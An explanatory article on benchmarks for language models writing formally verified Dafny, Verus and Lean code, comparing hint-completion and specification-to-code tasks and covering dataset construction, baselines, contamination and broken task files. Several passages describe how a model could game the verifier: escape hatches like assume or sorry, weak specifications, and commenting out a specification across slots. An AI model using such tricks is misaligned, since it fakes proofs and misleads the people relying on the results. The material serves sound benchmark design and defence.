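# Hint completion and specification-to-code tasks in benchmarks for formally verified code

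## What each format supplies and what it leaves to the model

Formal verification uses machine-checked proof to show that a program does what a precise written statement requires. Unlike testing, which runs a program on a sample of inputs, a proof covers every input that the statement allows. Engineers use formal verification mostly for cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating-system kernels, where one missed case can have serious consequences. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) estimates that proving a program correct can take over ten times the human effort of writing it. Language models might take over part of that work, and researchers have built benchmarks to measure how much of it they can do.

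Most of these benchmarks set one of two tasks. In hint completion, the model receives a finished program and a specification of what it must do, and adds only the intermediate facts that the verification software needs. In specification-to-code tasks, which many papers call vericoding, the model receives only the specification and writes both the program and the proof.

### One program and its parts

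DafnyBench consists of 782 verified programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Loughridge and colleagues print one of them in an appendix, a binary search that looks for a number `x` in a sorted array `a` by repeatedly halving the range that could contain `x`. The comments in this listing were added to mark the parts and explain the steps.

```
function sorted(a: array<int>): bool       // definition used below
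  reads a                                  // may inspect the array
{
  forall i, j: int ::                      // for any two positions,
    0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j] // the earlier element is not larger
}

method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (index: int)  // signature
  requires sorted(a)                                  // precondition
  ensures 0 <= index < a.Length ==> a[index] == x     // postcondition 1
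  ensures index == -1 ==>                             // postcondition 2
    forall i: int :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != x
{
  var low := 0;                          // implementation starts
  var high := a.Length - 1;
  var mid := 0;
  while (low <= high)                                 // loop guard
    invariant 0 <= low <= high + 1 <= a.Length        // hint 1
    invariant x !in a[..low] && x !in a[high + 1..]   // hint 2
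  {
    mid := (high + low) / 2;             // middle of the remaining range
    if a[mid] < x {
      low := mid + 1;                    // continue to the right of the middle
    } else if a[mid] > x {
      high := mid - 1;                   // continue to the left of the middle
    } else {
      return mid;                        // found
    }
  }
  return -1;                             // not in the array
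}
```

The specification is the formal statement of what the program must do. It consists of the method's signature (its name, inputs and outputs), the precondition after `requires`, the two postconditions after `ensures`, and the definition of `sorted`, which the precondition uses. The arrow `==>` means "implies". The precondition means that the caller must supply a sorted array. The postconditions mean that if the result is a valid position in the array, `x` is at that position, and if the result is -1, `x` is not in the array.

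The implementation is the executable code meant to satisfy the specification: the three variables, the loop and the return statements. The remaining two lines, which begin with `invariant`, are hints. A hint is a loop invariant or assertion that helps the verifier prove the program correct without changing what the program computes. An assertion, written `assert`, states a fact that holds at one point in the code. A loop invariant states a fact that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. `BinarySearch` needs two invariants and no assertions.

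### Why the verifier needs the invariants

A proof about a loop has to cover every possible number of passes, because that number isn't known in advance. Once the loop is over, Dafny therefore ignores its body and reasons only from the invariants and the fact that the guard is false. Gauci (2018), in *Dafny*, illustrates this with a loop that hands out audio guides to visitors, adding one to a counter while the counter is below the number of people. The two numbers are clearly equal at the end, but Dafny cannot prove it from the false guard alone, which implies only that the counter is at least the number of people. Dafny can prove equality once it also has the invariant that the counter never exceeds the number of people.

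A similar restriction applies inside the loop. According to course notes from LEAP at Chapman, Dafny discards all earlier facts about the variables a loop changes when it enters the loop, so in `BinarySearch` the verifier can no longer use the fact that `low` started at 0.

Loughridge and colleagues also print the method without its two invariants. The executable code is identical, but Dafny now reports two errors. The first is "index out of range" at the first reading of `a[mid]`, because nothing now confines `low` and `high` to the array and `mid` could be any integer. The second is at the final `return -1`, where Dafny cannot prove the second postcondition, that `x` is absent. Dafny can still prove the first postcondition without the invariants. At `return mid`, both comparisons have failed, so `a[mid]` must equal `x`. At `return -1`, the condition that the index is a valid position is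 false, so the implication is true.

Once the invariants are back in `BinarySearch`, Dafny has to prove that they hold when the loop starts, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition once the loop guard is false. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) sets out the same three conditions for a simpler loop.

1. At the start `low` is 0 and `high + 1` is the length of the array, so the first invariant holds. The second holds too, because the stretch of array before `low` and the stretch after `high` are both empty.
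2. During a pass the guard gives `low <= high`, so `mid` lies between them and, by the first invariant, inside the array. This removes the index error. If `a[mid]` is smaller than `x`, then so is everything before it, because the array is sorted. Moving `low` to `mid + 1` therefore excludes only elements that cannot be `x`. The case where `a[mid]` is larger is the mirror image.
3. When the guard fails, `low` is greater than `high`. The first invariant allows it to exceed `high` by at most one, so `low` equals `high + 1`. The two excluded stretches now meet and cover the whole array, and `x` is in neither. That is the second postcondition.

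Only step 2 uses the precondition, and the second invariant carries its consequences from one iteration to the next. Whoever writes these two lines has to understand why binary search is correct, even though the search code is already provided.

Dafny has to prove each invariant and assertion it uses, so a false hint produces an error and cannot make an incorrect program pass. But a correct program fails if a hint is missing, as the stripped `BinarySearch` does. According to Dafny's introductory guide, the two main causes of verification errors are a specification that is inconsistent with the code and a verifier that cannot find the proof. These can be difficult to tell apart, and a benchmark records both as failures.

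### Automatic solvers and written proofs

The three steps above are for human readers, and a Dafny user doesn't write them down. As Gauci describes it, Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie, and the Boogie tool derives logical formulas from the translation. These formulas are called proof obligations, and if all of them are true, the program meets its specification. Z3, an automatic SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, then tries to prove them. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, also relies on an SMT solver. No such solver can decide every formula. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlgoVeri* that a solver may run forever or return "unknown", and verification then fails without showing whether the program meets its specification. An extra assertion can help by breaking a long step into shorter ones.

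Lean, by contrast, is a proof assistant in which the user writes the proof, usually as a series of tactics. A tactic is a command that transforms the statement still to be proved, and the proof is complete when nothing is left to prove. Lean turns the tactics into a full formal proof, which a trusted core called the kernel then checks.

Zhao and colleagues print the same search program in all three languages, which shows how the work differs. The program scans a sorted sequence for the first element that is at least as large as a target. The Dafny version has three invariants and one assertion. The Verus version has six invariants, an explicit argument that the loop terminates, and a block of proof that converts Rust's machine integers into mathematical ones. Because Rust integers have a fixed size, a Verus proof may also have to show that a sum such as `high + low` does not overflow, which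 cannot happen with Dafny's unbounded integers. The Lean version uses a recursive main function instead of a loop, and each call takes as an argument a proof that all elements before the current position are smaller than the target. This property is also one of the Dafny invariants, but in Lean the author must supply its proof as well as state it.

The languages also differ in where the proof goes. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes Dafny and Verus code as interleaving implementation and proof within one body. In Lean, the signature and implementation form a definition, while the conditions and their proof form a separate theorem, though programmers can mix implementation and proof, as the Lean search program shows. Deleting hints from a finished program therefore suits Dafny and Verus. The nearest equivalent in Lean is to keep the definition and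 delete the theorem's proof, which leaves far more to write.

### The two tasks on the same program

Deleting the two `invariant` lines from `BinarySearch` and keeping the rest turns it into a hint-completion task. Loughridge and colleagues made DafnyBench this way, removing all `assert` and `invariant` statements from every program in the collection. The model may supply any hints that lead the verifier to a proof, even if they differ from the originals.

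Deleting everything between the method's outer braces turns it into a specification-to-code task, leaving the signature, the precondition, the postconditions and the definition of `sorted`. Bursuc and colleagues define such a task as a specification with the definitions it refers to and, optionally, a plain-language description. They built their benchmark by removing implementations and proofs from existing sources and by writing or translating specifications. The solution contains the implementation, the proof, and any helper functions and lemmas (auxiliary statements with their own proofs) that the model adds.

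| | Hint completion | Specification-to-code |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives | specification and implementation | specification, sometimes with a description in ordinary language |
| The model writes | loop invariants and assertions | implementation, invariants, assertions, and any helper functions and lemmas |
| Must stay unchanged | specification and implementation | specification, including the definitions it uses |
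| Missing from `BinarySearch` | two lines | the whole body of the method |

Specification-to-code tasks let the model choose the algorithm, while hint completion requires it to prove the program it receives, however awkward that program is. The specification above does not require a binary search. A loop that inspects every element from left to right also satisfies both postconditions. This loop does not rely on the array being sorted, and the only fact it has to maintain between iterations is that `x` is not among the elements already inspected. That invariant is much easier to find than the pair above. The model is therefore free to choose the program that is easiest to prove. Bursuc and colleagues deliberately allow it to change its implementation over several attempts to make the proof easier.

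Papers use different names for these tasks. Loughridge and colleagues call theirs `fill_hints` and use the word "annotations" in their prompts. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish "verification" from "vericoding". In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) call supplying invariants and assertions "proof synthesis" and supplying executable code "program synthesis", and they run the same system on a benchmark of each kind. Zhao and colleagues use "proof artifacts" for hints, lemmas and Lean tactics. In some benchmarks the model also writes the specification, which adds the problem of judging whether it has specified the right thing. VerifyThisBench, for example, starts from a description in ordinary language.

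Choosing between the two formats means choosing which parts of a program to trust and which to test. The score does not test the parts that the benchmark supplies, and the model can get the parts it writes past the verifier without doing the intended work. A high score in hint completion is therefore no evidence that a model could have written `BinarySearch`. A high score on specification-to-code tasks does cover writing programs, but only if each specification rules out unwanted programs. Anyone who builds or reads such a benchmark needs to know how far each format can close its loopholes, and what its success rate still measures once they are closed.

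Verifier acceptance, the report of no errors on a submitted file, does not settle that question. The most direct way to get a file accepted without a proof is to use an escape hatch, a language construct that makes the verifier accept an unproved statement, such as `assume` in Dafny or `sorry` in Lean. An `assume` looks like an `assert` hint, but Dafny accepts it without the proof that an `assert` requires.

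A weak specification also accepts programs its author would call wrong. In Dafny's guide, the method `Abs` is meant to return the absolute value of a number, but its only postcondition is that the result is not negative, so a body that always returns 0 satisfies it. The postconditions of `BinarySearch` are also too weak, since they allow a result of -2.

Specifications and proofs can use a ghost definition, but executable code cannot call it. This matters when a specification computes the correct answer, because a model that can call the definition does not need to write an implementation. Verus marks ghost definitions with the keyword `spec`. In Dafny 3, a plain `function` like `sorted` was ghost, but in Dafny 4, which Loughridge and colleagues used, executable code can call it unless the declaration includes `ghost`.

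## Making a hint-completion task from a verified program

A hint-completion task starts as a program that the verifier accepts, so it has at least one known solution. A benchmark builder needs many verified programs, which are scarce. Loughridge and colleagues took most of the programs for DafnyBench from GitHub.

### From 15,000 files to 782 programs

Loughridge and colleagues searched GitHub for every public Dafny file published before the end of 2023 and collected about 15,000. Removing duplicates left about 5,000.

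To find duplicates, they treated each file as a set of n-grams, which are runs of *n* adjacent symbols. The Jaccard similarity of two files A and B is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Computing J(A, B) for every pair of files is slow, so the script uses an approximation called minhash. A hash function assigns a number to each n-gram, and the script keeps only the smallest number for each file. Any n-gram in the two files is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the files have the same minimum only if they share that n-gram. The probability that their minimums agree is therefore J(A, B). Repeating this with 250 hash functions gives each file a fingerprint of 250 numbers. The script groups files with matching fingerprints and keeps one from each group.

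How many near-duplicates this step removes depends on how much of the fingerprint has to match. The published pseudocode compares fingerprints in blocks, and a comment in it recommends using a single block. If that block holds all 250 numbers, two files with Jaccard similarity J match with probability J^250. That is about 8% for a similarity of 0.99, so this setting removes little besides exact copies. Even a looser setting would keep two students' different solutions to the same exercise. The dataset may contain such solutions, since its source repositories have names such as `dafny-exercises`, `CVS-handout1` and `assertive-programming-assignment-1`.

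Loughridge and colleagues then ran Dafny 4.3.0 on each remaining file and discarded those that did not verify. They also removed the files that belonged to Clover, an earlier benchmark they added separately. This left 1,112 files. Each had to verify on its own, so DafnyBench has no programs that span several files. Loughridge and colleagues suggest adding such programs to enlarge the benchmark.

Two more filters cut the collection from 1,112 files to 556. One excluded the 374 files with no `ensures` clause, because the verifier has little to prove without a postcondition. The other excluded the 459 files with neither an `assert` nor an `invariant`, because they contain no hints to delete. The two groups overlapped by 277 files.

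Loughridge and colleagues brought DafnyBench to 782 programs by adding 62 textbook programs from Clover and 164 from dafny-synthesis, a set of basic Python exercises that GPT-4 translated into Dafny. They warn that translation by GPT-4 may favour problems that GPT-4 can verify, and they included programs from GitHub that people had verified partly to offset this. The average program has about two methods, one function and 1.4 lemmas. It is about 1,900 characters long and has 261 characters of hints.

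### What the deletion removes and what it leaves

Deleting the `assert` and `invariant` statements leaves the specification, the implementation and any other proof text, such as calls to lemmas and the `decreases` clauses that help Dafny prove that loops and recursion terminate. A lemma loses the assertions inside its proof but keeps its statement, so the model is still given the auxiliary facts the original author used.

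The task file does not mark where the hints were removed. Loughridge and colleagues decided against placeholder comments because they would make the task easier and less like real use, where nobody knows in advance where a hint belongs. The lack of a marker matters little for invariants, since Dafny only accepts them between the loop guard and the loop body. An assertion, however, can go almost anywhere in a method, and finding the right place may take most of the effort.

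Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, print an example. Their method decides whether a value occurs exactly once in an array `a`. Its loop invariants are correct, but Dafny rejects the program until someone adds this line after the loop:

```
assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];
```

The line only states that the whole array equals the array up to its last element. The invariants describe the part of the array the loop has already read, while the postcondition describes the whole array. Dafny does not connect the two without help. A comment marking a gap after the loop would have given the model a strong clue.

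In DafnyBench, the model returns the complete program, so the evaluation has to check that the model left the supplied parts unchanged. A benchmark can instead mark a gap in the program, called a slot, and insert the model's text there while keeping everything else unchanged.

### Tasks that pass with nothing added

Some programs still verify after losing all their hints. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* calls such cases "trivial proofs" when they occur in Verus.<br>

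Loughridge and colleagues found that the verifier accepts 26.9% of the task files in DafnyBench unchanged. This is the no-model baseline, the score a program would get by returning every file as it was. CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model they tested, scored barely higher because it could copy programs that already passed but failed to add hints to the others.

The paper also gives a count for each source, from which the shares below follow.

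| Source | Programs | Verify with nothing added | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 556 | 113 | 20.3% |
| Clover | 62 | 23 | 37.1% |
| dafny-synthesis | 164 | 72 | 43.9% |
| Total | 782 | 208 | 26.6% |

The total differs by two from the published baseline of 26.9%, or 210 of the 782 programs. Loughridge and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is too small to affect any comparison between models.

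The filters let such programs through because they test only whether a file contains a hint, and a programmer may leave an assertion in a file after the proof no longer needs it. The share in dafny-synthesis is probably also high because many of its programs have no loops and so need no loop invariants. Banerjee and colleagues count loops in only 79 of its 164 programs, compared with 600 of the 782 in DafnyBench as a whole.

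A benchmark builder can test which hints a proof needs. *AutoVerus* (2024), which presents a system that writes Verus proofs, describes deleting loop invariants until the proof would fail if any one of the rest were removed. In one group of tasks, the system had written an average of 22.2 invariants per task, of which 9.6 were unnecessary. Applying the same procedure to the original programs would show how much a model has to supply. The number of deleted characters can overstate this amount.

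Another option is to use only tasks in which the starting program fails to verify. *DAISY* (2025) builds such tasks by removing assertions from DafnyBench programs. Programs in one set are missing one assertion, those in another are missing two, and those in the last are missing all of them, with a minimum of three. Returning the program unchanged therefore never passes, and the sets are graded by how much of the proof is missing. However, the tasks test only assertions, and finding loop invariants is a large part of the work in DafnyBench.

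The baseline can be even higher where the solver suits the problems. Bakšys, Zetzsche and Bouissou (2025) translated 488 mathematics problems from Lean into Dafny for *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, many of them from school competitions and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem is a lemma with preconditions, postconditions and an empty proof. As in hint completion, the model supplies only what the verifier needs to accept a given statement, although here there is no program to write or annotate.

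Dafny accepts the empty proof for 95 of the 244 test problems (38.9%) and 106 of the 244 validation problems (43.4%). One of these problems is the first from the 1959 Olympiad, which is to prove that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor for any positive whole number n. The Dafny proof is a pair of empty braces, while the Lean proof that Bakšys and colleagues print beside it takes many lines of algebra.

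They also ran `grind`, Lean's most comprehensive automatic tactic, on the same test problems. It solved 79 (32.4%). Dafny solved 67 of these, missed the other 12, and solved 28 that `grind` did not. A no-model baseline therefore depends on the verifier as well as the tasks, so a baseline measured in one language cannot be used for another.

A hint-completion task also depends on the material that comes with it. Dafny has no built-in logarithm or greatest common divisor, so the benchmark supplies them as axioms, which Dafny accepts without proof. Their postconditions give the solver facts it can use. Bakšys and colleagues report checks indicating that a large hidden library does not explain the main result.

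An earlier version of their paper gives a test baseline of 99 problems, or 40.6%. Both versions used Dafny 4.11.0 with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, but the earlier one allowed five attempts instead of four. Such settings also matter for DafnyBench. Loughridge and colleagues used Dafny 4.3.0, whereas Banerjee and colleagues used 4.11.0, which may verify a different set of stripped programs. Anyone reporting a new result should remeasure the baseline with the same Dafny version and time limit.

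### Seventy task files that did not compile

A program stripped of its hints should fail because a proof is missing. Banerjee and colleagues found that 70 of the 782 DafnyBench task files (9%) failed because they were not valid Dafny. The original programs compiled, but deleting the hints had broken them.

Their example is a method that adds one to every odd number in an array. One of its invariants spans three lines. The listing below shows the loop header after deletion, with comments added to mark what is missing.

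```
while i < s.Length
    // deleted: invariant 0 <= i <= s.Length
    // deleted: first line of the second invariant ("for every position j before i")
      if old(s[j]) % 2 == 1 then s[j] == old(s[j]) + 1  // left behind
      else s[j] == old(s[j])                            // left behind
    // deleted: the third invariant
{
```

Deleting the lines that began with `invariant` left the two continuation lines behind. Dafny cannot parse the result because only clauses such as invariants can appear between the loop's guard and its body.

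DafnyBench's prompt tells the model not to modify the given lines. Without breaking this rule, the model can repair this file only by restoring the missing first line before the fragment, so it has to use the original author's invariant, most of which the fragment already reveals. Such a task measures how a model handles a damaged file and is weak evidence of whether it can find an invariant.

Banerjee and colleagues repaired all 70 files. The repair raised their system's success rate by 3.58 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28 more programs) and by 3.96 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (31 more). Published DafnyBench results may therefore differ by a few points because they used different versions of the files. The repair could also change the baseline, which counts files that pass with nothing added, because a file that does not compile cannot pass unchanged.

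They made the repair with Dafny's own parser, which reads a program's structure and so can tell where an invariant ends, however many lines it covers. A builder should also check that each stripped file still compiles before giving it to a model. The success rate from DafnyBench's baseline run could not reveal the damage on its own, because syntax errors and failed proofs both count as failures. Breen and colleagues ran this kind of check on their own specification-to-code benchmark and report that all 250 specifications parse and pass Dafny's type resolution.

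### Solved programs in the training data

Scraping also risks contamination, which careful deletion cannot fix. The programs were public before they became tasks, so a model may have seen the solutions during training. Loughridge and colleagues describe this as a potentially significant limitation that could inflate some models' scores. They list the repositories they used and ask that models tested on DafnyBench ideally not be trained on them, but they cannot enforce this.

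Hint completion may be especially exposed to contamination. On average, hints make up only about 14% of a DafnyBench program's text, so the task file keeps most of the original word for word. A model that has memorised the program can use this text as a cue to recall the missing lines.

Loughridge and colleagues published the benchmark with every solved program, its stripped version, and files in which language models had filled the hints back in. A model trained on data collected after the release could have learned from any of these files, even if its developers excluded the original repositories.

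Some researchers also use DafnyBench programs for training. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on attempts at benchmark tasks, then tested them on 197 DafnyBench programs. They excluded these programs and all attempts at them from the fine-tuning data. This prevents leakage from fine-tuning, but the original models may already have seen the programs during earlier training.

Newer pipelines are meant to avoid public solutions altogether. In an abstract in the programme for POPL 2026, a programming languages conference, Changjie Wang and colleagues describe TACoDafny, which generates Dafny programs from descriptions of programming problems. It produced 76 Dafny programs with verifiable properties from the first 200 problems on LeetCode, a coding practice website. A benchmark builder could delete the hints from such programs in the usual way.

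Using new Dafny programs for LeetCode problems removes the most direct form of contamination, in which the model has seen the same Dafny file with its hints. A model may still know the algorithm and why it works, because LeetCode problems and solutions in other languages have been public for years. Once the new programs are released with their solutions, later models could also train on them, so a builder who wants the protection to last has to keep the solved files private or keep generating new tasks.

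Programs could also come from a fresh scrape, because much more Dafny code is now available. Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files through GitHub's code search in June 2026, whereas Loughridge and colleagues collected roughly 15,000. This comparison is only approximate, because the searches may not count files in the same way. Files published after a model's training data ends would carry less risk of contamination than older ones, provided they are not copies of earlier programs. Removing duplicates is therefore important for limiting contamination as well as for variety.

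### Hint completion in Verus

Researchers working on Verus had too little public code to repeat DafnyBench's approach. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024) reports fewer than 500 verified Verus files on GitHub. According to *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), the 150 tasks in Verus-Bench, the collection used in *AutoVerus*, were mainly made by converting programs from ordinary coding benchmarks into Rust and writing the specifications and proofs by hand. This takes more labour per task, but the proofs were not already on the internet when the benchmark was made.

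*Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) extends the same 150 programs by writing out intermediate steps from the solver's proofs. The extended programs have 15.47 more assertions on average. Deleting hints from such a program can test steps that the original author left to the solver.

The source of the programs also determines which hints a model has to find. Loop invariants make up 64% of the proof text in Verus-Bench. The tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench come from larger system projects, where loops are rare, and invariants make up less than 2% of the proof. Most of the proof consists of lemmas and other steps. A deletion rule like DafnyBench's, which removes only assertions and invariants, would leave much of that proof in the file.

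## Making a specification-to-code task

A specification-to-code task can be made from a formal specification alone, without a verified program. Language models can write and translate specifications in large numbers. Bursuc and colleagues used language models to build a benchmark of more than 10,000 tasks, compared with 782 in DafnyBench. However, a specification that nobody has implemented may be impossible to implement.

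### Sources and counts

Bursuc and colleagues took some tasks from the verification benchmarks DafnyBench, VerifiedCogen (Rust programs with Verus specifications), and VERINA and CLEVER (both in Lean). Others come from HumanEval and APPS, which describe Python programming problems in ordinary language, and from FVAPPS, which has Lean specifications for part of APPS. The remaining tasks start from descriptions of mathematical functions. Two sets use the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing. A third, BigNum, covers arithmetic on the very large numbers used in cryptography. Bursuc and colleagues wrote BigNum themselves in Dafny, and made 62 tasks out of 13 functions by varying which helper functions each task includes.

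| Source | Original material | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVAPPS | Lean specifications | – | – | 4,006 |
| APPS (test set) | Python problems | 677 | 536 | 676 |
| NumPy Triple | documentation | 603 | 581 | 603 |
| DafnyBench | verified Dafny programs | 443 | 440 | 440 |
| VerifiedCogen | Rust programs with Verus specifications | 172 | 172 | 172 |
| VERINA | Lean specifications | 157 | 156 | 189 |
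| HumanEval | Python problems (Lean version from CLEVER) | 162 | 161 | 161 |
| BigNum | Dafny, written for the benchmark | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| NumPy Simple | documentation | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| Total | | 2,334 | 2,166 | 6,368 |

These 10,868 tasks remained after compilation, formatting and quality checks, and the experiments used only them. The paper's abstract gives a total of 12,504 specifications (3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean), which covers everything the pipeline generated, including files that failed the checks. The two sets of figures are easy to confuse because 2,334 is both the number of Verus tasks generated and the number of Dafny tasks kept.

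Both totals count translations of the same problem separately, and most problems outside FVAPPS appear in all three languages. Adding the largest count for each source gives an estimate of about 6,400 distinct problems. The abstract's 6,174 "new unseen problems" also include translations of older tasks, such as DafnyBench programs in Lean. FVAPPS supplies more than a third of the kept tasks. Bursuc and colleagues report FVAPPS results separately because its specifications are weaker.

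The counts come from the September 2025 paper. Bursuc and colleagues published a later version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, with Ionel Emilian Chiosa as first author. The task list in their repository is labeled v1 and has 12,504 entries, and the accompanying notes mention no second version. The repository also has a separate folder of specifications that do not compile, for anyone who wants to study how to repair them.

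### Emptying the program

When a source includes a solution, Bursuc and colleagues delete the implementation and all helper lemmas and proofs, so a model working on a specification-to-code task has to find the lemmas itself. In contrast, DafnyBench leaves the statement of each lemma in the file.

The Python problems and the NumPy documentation contain no formal specifications, so a language model has to write them from the descriptions, a step called autoformalization. For APPS, Bursuc and colleagues generated 883 Dafny specifications from the 5,000 problems in the test set and kept 677.

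Tags then divide each file into parts. In this layout, the `BinarySearch` program from DafnyBench would look roughly like this, with square brackets standing for code from the earlier listing:

```
// <vc-preamble>                     definitions the specification uses
[the function sorted]
// </vc-preamble>

// <vc-helpers>                      slot 1: the model's functions and lemmas
// </vc-helpers>

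// <vc-spec>                         signature and conditions
[the first line of BinarySearch, its precondition and both postconditions]
// </vc-spec>

// <vc-code>                         slot 2: implementation and hints
{
  assume {:axiom} false;             // placeholder
}
// </vc-code>
```

The placeholder lets the builder compile the file before anyone has solved it. Dafny accepts the method without a real body because anything follows from a false assumption. Verus files use `assume(false)` the same way. A Lean file has one `sorry` in place of the implementation and another in place of the proof. An untouched task file can therefore pass the verifier, so to count it as unsolved, the benchmark needs a separate check for constructs that bypass verification.

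Some Lean files end with a postamble, which contains unit tests meant as an extra check on the finished implementation. The model does not see these tests, because it could otherwise write a program that merely passes them. According to the paper's results section, the FVAPPS runs did not apply the tests, but according to its appendix, they did.

### What happened to the DafnyBench programs

DafnyBench programs often contain several methods. Bursuc and colleagues split these programs into tasks with one method each, plus whatever that method depends on, and dropped files that contain no method. This produced 929 Dafny tasks, of which 443 (48%) passed the checks.

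DafnyBench lost a larger share of its tasks than any other source. Of the 695 Dafny tasks that failed, 486 came from DafnyBench, 206 from APPS and three from the other six sources combined. Bursuc and colleagues do not give the reasons. Splitting is a likely cause, since a method taken out of its file no longer compiles without the types and functions it uses.

A result labelled "DafnyBench" can therefore refer to the 782 original hint-completion tasks or to these 443 specification-to-code tasks. Bursuc and colleagues report results on both. The smaller set omits much of the original material, so the change of format alone does not explain a difference between the two scores.

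After the split, each task is self-contained. Tan pairs the benchmark with Dalek Bench, where the model must complete or repair proofs inside an existing Lean project using that project's definitions and lemmas. Success there also depends on finding the right material in the repository.

### Translation and quality checks

Bursuc and colleagues used a language model to translate the specifications so they could offer the same problem in several languages. The model receives a tagged file and rewrites it in the target language. If the verifier reports errors, the model receives them along with its earlier attempts and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. It successfully translated 99.4% of the 172 VerifiedCogen tasks from Verus into Lean, using 1.1 million tokens.

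A translation can compile but specify a different problem from its source. Bursuc and colleagues therefore had a language model compare each translation with its source and look for changes such as a postcondition reduced to `ensures true` or a function body replaced by a default value. They also read a random sample themselves and found a few specifications that trivial programs could satisfy.

Number types are particularly hard to translate from Dafny to Verus. One BigNum task asks for the sum of two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits. The Dafny version stores the digits as `int`, an unbounded mathematical integer. The Verus version stores them as eight-bit machine integers and converts them to mathematical integers in its specification. In Verus, `int` is a ghost type, used for specifications and proofs, so a translator cannot copy it from Dafny into the signature of an executable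 function. The quality check flagged ghost-type problems in 150 of the 440 DafnyBench tasks in Verus. Even the Verus prompt includes a sample helper function that takes and returns `int` but appears to be executable.

The same check gives every file a quality score:

score = 1 − Σ wᵢnᵢ

nᵢ is the number of issues of type i in the file, and wᵢ is the weight of that type, where the weights sum to 1. The issues include placeholder values, ghost-type problems and near-duplicates. Bursuc and colleagues store the score with each task as metadata. Many low-scoring files remain among the 10,868, so anyone running the benchmark has to decide whether to filter them out.

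Near-duplicates are the most common issue. A program finds them by converting each problem's description and specification into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looking for vectors that are close together. For example, two Dafny tasks both require counting the integers between two limits that are divisible by a given number, and differ mainly in whether the limits may be negative. Near-duplicates make up 42.2% of the DafnyBench tasks in Dafny, which suggests that many similar exercises remained after DafnyBench removed duplicates. Splitting files may have added more. In BigNum the share is 98.4% by design, because its 62 tasks are variations on 13 functions. Its results therefore provide much less information than results on 62 independent problems would.

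*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) applies a stricter standard for including tasks. It uses only 423 Lean tasks, from BigNum, VerifiedCogen and VERINA, and excludes the rest because their specifications came from autoformalization, from translations of informal Python sources or partly from GitHub. This standard filters tasks by where the problem originated, but still allows machine translation, which produced the Lean versions of BigNum and VerifiedCogen, 234 of the 423 tasks. The Lean version of BigNum also has by far the lowest average quality score in the benchmark, 18.3 out of 100.

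AlgoVeri, by Zhao and colleagues, covers 77 classical algorithms. It requires the Dafny, Verus and Lean versions of each task to have the same functional contract, so scores in the three languages refer to the same problems. This allows a fairer comparison, but on a much smaller set of tasks.

### Running a task

A script runs each task in a loop:

1. The prompt contains the task file and asks for a list of text blocks, exactly one for each slot and in the same order.
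2. The script screens the blocks for escape hatches and other known ways around the verifier.
3. It inserts the blocks into the original file and runs the verifier on the result.
4. If the file passes both the screening and the verifier, the task counts as solved. Otherwise the next prompt contains the original file, the failed version and the error messages.

The model has five attempts, one initial answer and four repairs, except on BigNum, where it has ten. All attempts belong to one continuous history, so a result from the same number of independent attempts would not be directly comparable. Bursuc and colleagues suggest investigating whether a model can become stuck in a bad approach that a fresh start would avoid.

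The Lean prompts allow a temporary `sorry` in early attempts so the model can get error messages about the rest of its proof. The model must remove every `sorry` from its slots before the task counts as solved. The Dafny and Verus prompts never allow constructs that bypass verification.

Since the script rebuilds the file from its own copy, the model cannot weaken a postcondition by editing it. However, in a Dafny file, the helper slot comes before the specification and the code slot comes after it, so a model could comment out the specification by opening a comment in the first slot and closing it in the second. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated this, though no model did it in their experiments. A builder can prevent it by requiring each block to close any comment it opens.

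Bursuc and colleagues spent about $25,000 on model access, but they point out that a smaller run can reproduce a large difference between models. For example, GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 4,006 FVAPPS tasks should also show up in a random sample of 100.

### Writing code and proof together

A task from CLEVER shows why it helps to let a model revise its program along with the proof. The task asks for the nth number in a sequence that begins 0, 0, 2, 0, where every later number is the sum of the previous four. GPT-5 wrote a helper function that returns four consecutive numbers. To move forward one place, the helper drops the first number and appends the sum of all four. The implementation calls the helper and returns the first of its four numbers. GPT-5 also supplied a lemma stating that, for every n, the helper returns the numbers at positions n to n + 3. This is easy to prove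 by induction because the helper keeps exactly the values that the next step of the proof needs. If the four numbers are correct at one step, then three of them are still correct at the next, and the new one is the sum of the previous four, as the specification requires.

CLEVER and VERINA require the model to write the implementation first and then the proof. The second stage is much like hint completion, except that the model has to prove its own program correct.

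The sequential format shows where a model fails. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and He, 2026) scores code, specifications and proofs separately. With one trial per task, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but completed only 4.9% of the proofs. A joint score combines these abilities, so a failure could come from a wrong program, a missing invariant or a verifier that ran out of time. Bursuc and colleagues removed the parts of VERINA and CLEVER that require the model to write a specification, so results on their versions are not comparable with results on the originals, even though the problems are the same.

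### Tasks that may have no solution

Like hint-completion tasks, the 443 DafnyBench tasks in Dafny should have a known solution, because their original implementations passed the verifier. Their 880 translations into Verus and Lean are not guaranteed to have one, because a solution in Dafny does not show that the translated specification is satisfiable.

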